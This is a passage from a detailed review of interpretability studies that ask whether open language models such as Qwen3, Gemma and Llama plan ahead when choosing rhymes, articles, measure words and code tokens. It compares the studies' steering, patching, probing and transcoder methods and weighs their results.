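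Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. Setting the planning features to zero then did much less damage, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those for saying "an". A test in unrelated stories is also evidence against a direct link, because activating the planning features often made the models write the planned word but seldom made them put "a" or "an" in front of it.

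Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long unit and is just starting a familiar phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of mechanism appears for "is 1 dog", where this explanation is much less plausible.

#### Other languages and other models

The Spanish task did not provide similar evidence. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. These features responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen think the cause is Qwen3's weaker Spanish.

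They had more success in Chinese, where a number and a noun need a measure word between them, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". They wrote ten sentences with different measure words and swapped the planning features between each pair. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved the success rate, so the direct effect is larger than in English, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

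Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found signs of planning for "a" and "an" in three smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. Using Wikipedia text, they trained a linear map from the model's state just before an article to its state one token later. At best, the five most likely words in the mapped state included the word after the article about 90% of the time. They also used the map to find a direction in the earlier state that represents whether the word after the article starts with a vowel sound. Changing the state along this direction switched the article in at most 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

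This doesn't contradict the failure of the smallest Qwen3 models, because Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word. The steering result also has another possible explanation. "A" and "an" indicate whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, so the direction Kim and Lee changed may partly represent the model's choice of article rather than a forecast of the noun.

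### Rhyming couplets in Qwen3

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, whereas Haiku's rhyme features acted a whole line in advance. To test whether Qwen3 plans that far ahead, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B model write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. They used newly generated lines so that the models could not recite poems from their training data. Each model then wrote a second line, and a program used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the two lines rhymed.

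The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and the 14B model reached about 60%. Many of the failures matched only the vowel, as in "craze" and "page". If these count as rhymes, the models with at least 8 billion parameters succeeded in over 70% of cases and the 14B model in about 80%. The models' answers to the first line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" illustrate the progression.

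| Model | Second line | Match with "root" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | And where the stars are born, they sing. | None |
| 1.7B | two souls forever bound in love. | None |
| 4B | A love that grows beyond all doubt. | Final consonant only |
| 8B | A love that time cannot undo. | Vowel only |
| 14B | A love that grows in tender fruit. | Full rhyme |

Hanna and Ameisen then traced up to 100 successful couplets per model, working backwards from the rhyming word. The larger models share a recognisable mechanism. For most of the second line, the rhyme has little influence. A few tokens before the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the last word of the first line, where other features mark the end of that line. The heads move features for that word's sound, such as the "-ayed" of "stayed", to the current position, and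 these promote a rhyming word such as "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen tested the role of attention, which the graphs leave unexplained, through interventions:

- **End-of-line features in the second line:** multiplying them by 5 near the start made the line stop early. Setting them to −5 times their value after the line was complete made it continue.
- **End-of-line features in the first line:** setting them to −5 times their value reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Since every couplet in the test had originally rhymed, the starting point was 100%.
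- **Near-end features:** multiplying them by 5 made the rhyme arrive more than two tokens early in models above 0.6B. Setting them to −5 times their value again reduced rhyming to below 20% in these models.
- **Attention heads:** Hanna and Ameisen picked the five heads whose attention to the first line's ending fell most when they suppressed the near-end features. They redirected only that attention to the beginning-of-text token. Rhyming fell far below 100%, though not as far as when they suppressed the features themselves.

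The last test is especially useful because it changes very little else in the model. Together, the tests support a mechanism closer to improvisation than to the planning Anthropic found in Haiku. Qwen3 retrieves a sound when the line is nearly finished, whereas Haiku has features for whole words before the line begins.

### Steering towards a new rhyme

The sound features at the end of the first line could still act as a plan if they influenced the whole second line. They were hard to identify because Qwen3 represents a rhyme's vowel and final consonant with separate features. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that respond mainly to short tokens, are not specific to one word, and have the same opening vowel or final consonant in at least 7 of their 10 strongest examples. They estimate that this rule misses many sound features but rarely selects other features by mistake.

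For each couplet, the researchers multiplied the original sound features at the end of the first line by −3. They then added the sound features of a random couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their original activation. They found both values by manual search. After these changes, the 8B and 14B models ended about 40% of their second lines with the new rhyme, or up to 60% if lines that matched only the vowel are included. This is a substantial effect, since these models produce a full rhyme only about 50% to 60% of the time without intervention.

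Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, and it meets their first condition. But a model that improvised would probably pass the same test, because it would also have to retrieve the sound of the first line when it reached the last word, and the intervention changes what it would retrieve. The result is therefore weaker evidence of planning than Haiku's response to an injected word. Evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme has to come from the words between the first line and that last word.

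Those words did change. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than lines did under ordinary random sampling. A different line need not be a better lead-in to the new rhyme, however, so Hanna and Ameisen devised a test of fit. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the following should hold:

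$$P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{steered line}) > P(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{original line})$$

The model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line, which was written without steering toward that rhyme, as from the steered line. With steering turned off, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases when given the steered line and in nearly all cases when given the original line. That comparison is unfair, because the test included only couplets that had rhymed in the first place.

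The test of fit might miss some backward planning. A rhyme group contains many words, and most unfinished lines can end with at least one of them, so a line can suit the new rhyme without having been shaped for it. Preparation for one particular word, like the "lone white" before Haiku's "rabbit", would be hard to detect this way. The steering also stays on while the model chooses the last word. If it is strong enough to produce the rhyme after either line, a modest difference in fit will not affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen do not report running the test on a model known to plan backwards, so it is unclear how large a difference to expect. They conclude only that the models lack strong backward planning, and note that the larger models' results lean slightly in the expected direction.

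Using per-layer transcoders, the study therefore found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. Some later papers describe it differently. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) presents it as a reproduction of rhyme planning on Qwen3 with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Jacopin's later paper, which tests planning at the line break in models under 3B, repeats this description. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) says that researchers have so far applied transcoder circuits only to closed models such as Haiku, although it cites the Qwen3 study elsewhere.

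### Planning a few words ahead

In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for one specific rhyme word was active slightly before the model wrote that word, which is closer to Haiku's planned words. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the phrase "in the night". Such features might prepare a short phrase even if they do not shape a whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested this outside poetry, where the models had no rhyme to aim for. They took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and multiplied features of this kind by 3, 5 or 7 while each model continued the text. Amplifying the "night" features changed one continuation from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying features for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

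They judged each continuation on three criteria:

- **Word:** the continuation contains the target word, which a program checked.
- **Coherence:** the text makes sense up to that word. A Claude model judged this and agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 examples.
- **Adaptation:** the preceding words changed to fit the target. Hanna and Ameisen judged this by hand for 100 continuations per model that had passed the first two checks.

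Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the context more often, while coherence did not depend on size. But even in the 14B model, only 10% of continuations met all three criteria. Steering too strongly made models insert the word where it did not fit, or write nothing else.

This is the study's best evidence of backward planning beyond a single grammatical word, but the phrases are short and common. A feature that promotes "night" might also promote "in the" because the words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that these features belong to a general mechanism for boosting phrases that end in the planned word, but they call their uncertainty "rather high".

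## Whether models under 3B parameters plan a rhyme at the line break

Hanna and Ameisen looked for signs that Qwen3 prepares a whole line for its rhyme. They did not repeat the experiment that tied Haiku's plan to one place in the prompt, where changing the planned word worked only at the line break. Jacopin tried this in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a stress test from September 2026 on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. The study splits the Haiku result into three claims:

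1. The intervention works at only one position in the prompt.
2. That position is the line break before the line that contains the rhyme.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

A model that improvises chooses its rhyme at the last moment, so only an intervention at that moment changes the rhyme. Finding a single effective position therefore doesn't show that a model plans. Evidence of planning depends on what the model represents at the line break. Jacopin found a single effective position in all four models, but it was next to the rhyme word, and none of the tests found a plan at the line break.

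### Finding and changing the rhyme

Small base models need an example in the prompt to rhyme. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after a poem that already contained a rhyme. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems with the last word missing. In the main Gemma prompt, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops at "And found a hidden passage". The intervention is meant to make the model end the poem with "around" instead of a word ending in "-out".

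This requires features for both sounds. Jacopin compared the output direction of every feature in a CLT with the model's vector for every token, kept the features that matched an English word, and grouped them by rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Gemma's CLT with 426,000 features yielded 35 rhyme groups covering 98 words. Anthropic's researchers had instead found Haiku's features by tracing back from a word the model wrote. Jacopin's search finds only features that directly promote a word, and these tend to act just before the model writes it.

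At a chosen token, the intervention changes the model's vector in each affected layer roughly as follows:

$$h' = h + s\left(w_{new} - \sum_i w_{old,i}\right)$$

Here $w_{new}$ is the output direction of the feature for the new word, the $w_{old,i}$ are the output directions of the features for the original rhyme, and $s$ is the strength. Jacopin tried eight strengths at every position and recorded the probability of the new word as the next token.

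Subtracting the old features was meant to suppress them, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they were inactive at the position where the intervention worked. The intervention therefore only pushed the model away from one sound and towards another.

### The effective position is next to the rhyme

Jacopin ran the full search over positions and strengths on seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, with one prompt for each. The table shows the highest probability the new word reached.

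| Model | CLT features | Probability before | Highest probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426K in total | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524K in total | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16K per layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B (four combinations) | 20K per layer | at most $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | at most $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

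The peak was at the final prompt token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. The new word became probable enough to change the generated text only in the Gemma and Llama combinations in the first two rows. In the last four, it became more likely, but the model would still almost never write it.

To cover more rhymes, Jacopin reanalysed earlier sweeps over 444 pairs of a prompt and a new rhyme, all from Gemma and Llama at a fixed strength. In 247 pairs, the new word's probability at the best position was more than ten times its median over all positions, and the best position was always the final token. At the line breaks, the probability never rose above 3.3 times the median. The pairs reuse four prompts per model, so they amount to far fewer than 247 independent tests.

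One would expect any such push to have the most influence at the final token anyway. Jacopin checked this on three combinations by injecting ten random features in place of the chosen one. Each random feature promotes its own word, and in 25 of the 30 draws that word's probability also peaked at the final token. However, no random feature raised its word's probability above 0.3%, compared with 48% for "around" in Gemma and 85% for "that" in Llama. In Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen feature had only about four times the effect of the best random one, so Jacopin does not count that combination as evidence of a specific effect.

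The sweeps therefore show that the chosen features can determine a rhyme, but the position of the peak is weak evidence of how the models normally choose one. The same intervention had no effect at the line break, which is more informative. In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed at about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ there.

#### Looking for a plan among the active features

The features Jacopin steered might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin examined every CLT feature active at the line breaks, at a few tokens in the middle of lines, and at the final token. A feature counted as anticipating the rhyme if its output direction closely matched the target word or if at least two of the 20 words it promoted most were in the rhyme group.

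In Gemma, none of the features active at line breaks met this criterion, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% at line breaks and 2.06% mid-line. Jacopin writes that the rate at the line break never exceeded the mid-line rate, but in the published figures it was slightly higher in three of the five Qwen3 combinations, with the largest difference being 0.76% against 0.69%. These differences are slight among tens of thousands of active features and do not resemble a cluster of features for one or two candidate words.

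One of these Qwen3 1.7B combinations also had two features for the original rhyme active at line breaks. Changing those features at the line breaks had no effect on the new word at any strength. This was the closest match to Haiku's situation in any of the sweeps, but it involved a single prompt and a CLT that produced only weak effects anywhere.

The search could also miss planning features that represent a word without directly promoting it, because these could fail Jacopin's criterion. Haiku's "rabbit" features, for example, influenced the rhyme through other features.

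### Letting the model write the whole line

A model has nothing to plan if the prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break after the third line, intervened there, and let the model write the entire fourth line. Each of 36 runs produced 60 lines under each of four conditions (no intervention, subtracting the old rhyme, adding the new word, and both together), for a total of 8,640 lines.

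The table compares lines written without an intervention to lines written with both changes.

| Model and CLT | Injected word | Lines per condition | Lines opening with the word | Lines ending in the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426K | around | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5M | can | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524K | that | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16K per layer | myself | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

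In Gemma and Llama, the intervention strongly affected the first word of the line but hardly changed the rhyme at the end. With both changes, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines across the four combinations and was the first word in 1,540 of them. A typical Gemma line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

The increase from 21 to 38 in the first row includes lines that open with "around" and repeat it at the end, because these also count as having the new rhyme. When Jacopin excluded lines ending in the injected word, the increase was only from 17 to 23, which is within chance.

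Jacopin also repeated the count using only lines without "around", and the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. A fall was almost inevitable, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around" and at most 17 could have passed this stricter test. The result therefore does not support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself.

The runs were large enough to detect a change of rhyme in as few as about 1.3% of lines with the larger Gemma CLT, 1.7% in Llama and 6.1% with the smaller Gemma CLT. An effect close to Haiku's, where 70% of lines ended in the injected word, would have been obvious. But these limits apply only to the features Jacopin injected, which make a word more likely to come next. At the line break, that means the first word of the new line, and a line that opens with "around" is unlikely to end with it too. A feature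 that represented a word for later use might behave differently.

The Qwen3 result is much less informative. The injected word almost never appeared, and even without the injection the model rhymed in only 7 of 180 lines. Jacopin did not include Qwen3 1.7B in this experiment.

### Copying the line break from another poem

All these tests depend on having found the right features. Jacopin's last experiment avoids this dependence by using activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one prompt into another and needs no transcoder.

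The two prompts are identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme. Jacopin ran Gemma on one poem, the donor, and recorded its vector at the line break in every layer. These vectors then replaced the ones at the same line break in the other poem, the recipient:

$$h^{\ell}_{break}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{break}(\text{donor}) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

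Gemma then generated the fourth line, and later tokens that attended to the line break received the donor's information. Because the poems otherwise matched, a switch to the donor's rhyme would have been good evidence that the line break carried the rhyme.

Patching almost never switched the rhyme. The new line ended in the donor's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Copying one layer at a time produced the donor's rhyme in 10 cases. The recipient's own rhyme appeared in 357 lines without patching and 384 with it. If the line break alone had determined those rhymes, patching should have switched most of them, roughly 300, to the donor's rhyme.

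The copied vectors contained information about the donor. They differed measurably from the recipient's, and the new line opened with the donor's third-line rhyme word in 33 cases, compared with 4 without patching. Copying a prompt's vectors into itself changed nothing, as expected. Copying from a poem with the same rhyme but a different word also had no clear effect on how often Gemma rhymed.

Patching these vectors addresses much of the objection about features. A CLT computes its feature activations from the same vectors, so the patch carries over every feature at the line break, including ones Jacopin's search could not identify. Patching also requires no choice of strength.

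The experiment makes it very unlikely that the line break alone determines the rhyme, but the line break could still play a weaker role. The recipient's third line still ends in its original word, and Gemma can attend to that word when generating the rhyme, much as the larger Qwen3 models do. If Gemma stored a plan in several places, replacing one copy might not change the rhyme. Ma and Rui, who patched models from all three families, found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on its representation at the line break.

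#### Why only Gemma

The patching test needs poems in which the third line starts a new rhyme, because otherwise the first two lines would still indicate the old one. On such poems, Gemma rhymed in 20% to 42% of lines, but Llama rhymed in only 0% to 8%. Jacopin estimates that the test needs at least 15%, because a model that seldom rhymes has few rhymes to redirect. Llama's usable prompts in the other experiments mostly repeat one rhyme throughout, which makes the task easier but makes the prompts unsuitable for the patching test.

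Jacopin gives no corresponding figures for Qwen3, although the 7 rhymes in 180 lines suggest that Qwen3 0.6B would fail too. The strongest evidence against a plan at the line break therefore concerns only one model. Llama and Qwen3 rhyme poorly, which limits what any negative result for them can show.

### Attribution graphs were available

Jacopin explains the reliance on output directions by saying that attribution graphs are unavailable for these CLTs, which is incorrect. Jacopin also says elsewhere that no tool can produce these graphs at consumer scale, which is doubtful at least for Gemma.

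Hanna and colleagues had published the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B in November 2025. They made it with the 2.5-million-feature CLT, which comes from the same public collection that Jacopin used. The circuit-tracer package page lists all three Gemma and Llama CLTs in the stress test as supported. Jacopin also checked the stress test's code against circuit-tracer and found that the two matched on the most active features.

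The Qwen3 CLTs come from another developer, BluelightAI, which has also used them with circuit-tracer. Its *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders* presents a graph of Qwen3 1.7B completing a sentence about the US president in 2010. It identifies groups of features for presidents, years near 2010 and naming a political figure, and tests them by intervening on them.

Hardware may have been a constraint, but probably not a decisive one. Jacopin's graphics card had 16 GB of memory, which is just above the recommended minimum for Gemma 2 2B but may not be enough for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The smaller Gemma CLT would have been a reasonable place to start.

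A graph would have addressed the main weakness of the feature search because it would include features that act through intermediate steps and promote no rhyme word themselves. Jacopin could have let Gemma write a rhyming line, traced back from the rhyme word, and checked whether any features at the line break contributed. Finding none would not have settled the question either, because graphs leave attention unexplained, but the test would have been much closer to the original experiment.

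### The earlier reading of the same sweeps

Jacopin had interpreted similar results as a successful replication a few months before the stress test, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first posted in April 2026. The stress test cites this study for its original Gemma and Llama sweeps. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it.

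In the main Gemma example, the intervention raised the probability of "around" to 0.457 at the final token and had almost no effect at other tokens. Jacopin called the final token the planning site and said the sweep had the same shape as Haiku's. Jacopin acknowledged that Haiku's site was the line break, but treated the difference as a shorter gap between decision and output. But if no words separate the decision from the output, the decision can't be distinguished from improvisation.

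Anthropic's 70% is the share of poems in which Haiku ended its line with the injected word. The paper also presents this figure as matching a different measure, the share of sweeps that peak at the final token, which is between 62% and 85%.

The study offered further evidence for early commitment:

- **Attention:** during the intervention, one head in layer 21 of Gemma reduced its attention to the steered position from 0.32 to 0.27, the largest change of any head. Jacopin took this head to be the main carrier of the plan, but the measurement comes from one prompt.
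- **Skipped layers:** Gemma rhymed in 2 of 10 couplets normally and in none when Jacopin skipped layers 22 to 25. Ten couplets are too few to distinguish these results. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised the count to 8.
- **Late correction:** after steering Gemma towards "around", Jacopin added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. "Around" became slightly more likely and "back" stayed near zero. The model may have been unable to reverse its choice, or this particular push may have been too weak.
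- **Facts:** in Llama, Jacopin replaced the vectors at the subject of a factual prompt with those for a different subject. This changed the answer in 22.5% of cases in the first four layers and never in the last four.

The factual result can be explained without an irrevocable decision. By the last layers, attention has probably already moved the information from the subject to the final token, so changes at the subject come too late to affect the answer. Gemma 3 4B showed something similar with state capitals, where swapping the state at the last token seldom produced the new capital.

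Jacopin also tried six methods of changing the rhyme that did not use the successful CLT protocol, and none made the target word Gemma's top choice. The paper concluded that planning is visible only through CLTs. But those six methods faced a stricter test, since the CLT sweeps only had to raise the target's probability. A CLT also takes the model's own vectors as input, so any plan it can detect must be present in them.

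The stress test also uncovered a programming error in the earlier work. The code had given the CLT the residual stream after each MLP layer instead of the layer's input. As a result, three rhyme features appeared active at Gemma's final token when their correct activation was zero. The error did not affect the steering results, which use only output directions. The second version of the earlier paper includes a correction.

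### Planning in code by the same small model

A group using different tools had already failed to find a rhyme plan in Gemma 2 2B. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the chat-trained version the carrot couplet and then looked for planning in short Python programs. They used sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the MLP layers and counted a feature as planning if it met two conditions:

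- **It points to a later word.** The word must be among the ones the feature promotes most, and must not appear in the prompt.
- **It shapes the route to that word.** Subtracting the feature early must change the next token and at least one token before the later word, and must remove the later word from the output.

The second condition resembles Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning but is easier to meet, because it requires only that the earlier words change when the feature is removed, not that the original words led up to the later one.

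Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the features active while it wrote the earlier words met both conditions. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when Gemma combined cues about the sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". This result agrees with the stress test, but it comes from a single couplet.

The results were different in code. Nainani and colleagues were able to classify 24 of 60 programming tasks that Gemma could solve, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features promoting "1" were already active before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers subtracted these features, Gemma closed the bracket without writing the rule.

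Another of their examples is harder to accept as planning. Gemma had to compute tetrahedral numbers, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and wrote a formula containing $(n+2)$. The researchers trace the plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find", more than 160 tokens before the formula, when the model could have read only the opening words of the task. Subtracting the feature made Gemma write a different, incorrect program, but the change may have disturbed how it read the task.

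The strength of the interventions adds to the uncertainty. In several cases, strong steering turned the output into nonsense. Nainani and colleagues excluded those cases, but in their main experiments they did not compare the remaining changes with the effects of equally strong steering along unrelated features.

Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma on the 24 classified tasks. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. They suggest that chat training improves a model's choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The planning tasks may also have been harder, since the team selected all the tasks for being solvable by the chat version.

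In an earlier study, Jacopin considered testing code as well but gave up after scanning the 2.5-million-feature CLT for features specific to programming. For example, features that seemed to represent the keyword "for" actually represented the English preposition. Nainani and colleagues did not need such specialised features, because they looked for anything that promotes a later token, even an ordinary digit.

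Their sorting example is the most plausible sign of planning in a model this small. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma, but most of the tokens between them are standard Python syntax, so after an early choice about whether to include a sorting rule, Gemma has very few choices left before the index. A line of verse involves many more choices before the rhyme.

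## Rhyme planning in larger open models, measured with probes and steering vectors

The models in which Jacopin found no plan at the line break have fewer than three billion parameters, and most of them rhyme poorly. Two other studies from 2026 cover larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, and neither uses transcoders. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that training a CLT for even a modest model takes days on an expensive GPU. Ma and Rui compare the cost to that of a second training run. The simpler methods are much cheaper. On Manifund, a website for funding small projects, Maar puts the computing cost of the experiments at roughly $600 to $800.

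### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe takes the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and position and turns it into a guess about a later word:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The result $p$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on examples and test the probe's predictions on new ones. The model may never use the information that a probe finds.

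A steering vector tests use, because it changes what the model computes. To make a mean-difference steering vector, researchers run the model on many lines that rhyme with "sick" and many that rhyme with "pain". They average the model's vectors at the same token and layer in each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$s = m\,(\bar{h}_{pain} - \bar{h}_{sick})$$

The multiplier $m$ sets the strength of the steering vector $s$. The researchers add $s$ to the model's vector at that token in a new poem whose first line rhymes with "sick". If the second line now rhymes with "pain", the rhyme depends on what the model represents at that token.

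Probes and steering vectors don't need labelled features, but they also don't show the intermediate steps of a computation. A steering vector also picks up anything else that differs on average between the two groups of lines used to compute it, such as their themes.

### Redirecting the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, counting base and chat-trained versions separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. The researchers used 85 lines per rhyme to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. They steered between 20 pairs of rhymes and had each model write a second line 50 times for each test line. They set $m$ to 1.5, which had a more consistent effect than 1, and steered at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break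 after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they report the layer and position that worked best.

Larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and chat-trained versions did better than base versions. When steered toward a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two of the weakest rhymers, for which steering was much less successful.

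This is weak evidence of planning, because in every model steering worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. A vector that shifts "sick" towards "pain" there changes the sound the second line has to match. As in the steering experiment on Qwen3, a model that improvised would also change its rhyme.

#### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the earlier words of the second line lead up to its ending. They removed the last word of each second line and gave the model the rest without the first line. If the model had written those words without regard to the rhyme, it should complete them with the right sound only by chance, because the prompt no longer contains a word to rhyme with. All 23 models did better than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine rhymes appeared.

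Better-than-chance results do not necessarily show planning, because the two lines share a topic. For example, Gemma 2 9B continued the test line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". A line about birds might well end in "sing" even if the model had ignored the rhyme.

The steered lines help answer this objection because they follow the same first lines. When steered towards "-ight", Gemma wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the researchers repeated the test on steered lines, the models supplied the new rhyme nearly as often as they had supplied the old one for unsteered lines. Theme may still have some influence, because words such as "light", "bright" and "night" are related in meaning, and the steering vector could carry that shared meaning as well as the rhyme. The researchers reduced this risk by varying the rhyme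 words in the lines they used to compute the vectors.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3 with a similar-looking test, but they left the first line in place. The model could take the rhyme from that line, whatever the rest of the second line suggested. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive and could explain the different result. Their test can also detect preparation that begins only two or three words before the rhyme.

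Some evidence suggests that much of the preparation is this short. In the chat-trained Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that carry the rhyme to later tokens. They ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only towards the end of the second line.

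#### Articles and verbs

Maar and colleagues also tested short answers to questions, where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before a noun. For example, steering a question about an elephant towards "whale" should also change the article from "an" to "a". The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. But as in Kim and Lee's experiment, the vectors may have encoded the article as well as the noun.

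A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B separates the two better. Given a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost, the model normally answered that there "are 3" left. When steered towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never continued with "1". The steering vector therefore affected the number directly and not only through the verb. However, this was one of the prompts on which steering worked best. Across the test set, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

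### The line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B

Steering at the line break is closer to the Haiku experiment, because the line break has no sound of its own. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to that position and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and chat-trained versions. It appeared in the middle layers and was slightly weaker than the effect at the last word.

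A sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B contains a feature that resembles Haiku's planning features. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the break after the second line, where there is no rhyme left to plan. Maar and colleagues used the difference between this feature and one for "-eep" to steer at the line break of a poem whose first line ended in "weep". The second line switched to the "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same sound, but it is not especially active at line breaks, which is consistent with line-break steering failing in Llama.

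Gemma's feature represents a sound, whereas Haiku had features for particular words such as "rabbit". To look for word-level plans, Maar and colleagues steered at the line break towards one of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". In their one test poem, this changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models, but this is only a hypothesis because they tested two models on one poem.

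Gemma 3 27B can get the rhyme from either the last word or the line break. The researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both, and rhyming failed only when they blocked both. With one blocked, the model still rhymed well, but its lines prepared for the rhyme best when both were available.

### What a probe can read at the line break

Ma and Rui, both at Stanford University, tested separately whether information about the upcoming rhyme is present in a model and whether the model uses it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. To test for presence, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 1,200 rhyming couplets, cut off each second line, and had every model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the model's rhyme word and tested them on the other 200.

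The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight positions ahead, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break in couplets did far better, so the models do not carry this much information about distant words in ordinary text.

A high score at the line break could occur just because information about the first line's last word is available at every later token. Ma and Rui therefore compared it with the score at the next token, the first of the second line. In Gemma 3, the score was higher at the line break at every model size, and the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B but clear in the largest, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each figure comes from the layer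 with the largest gap, which tends to exaggerate small differences such as the one in Gemma 3 1B.

In all three families, the largest model had more information about the coming rhyme at the line break than just after it. Ma and Rui note that this could happen passively. If the line break attends strongly to the last word, its vector will contain the rhyme even if no later computation uses it.

### Only one model uses it

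Ma and Rui tested which models use the information by copying vectors between poems that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Both prompts contained the first few words of the second line. After a successful patch at the last word, a model continued the "fright" poem with "and hoped that someone would appear".

The table shows how often the new line took the other poem's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the vectors in every layer at once. Each figure covers 100 lines from five pairs of prompts.

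| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
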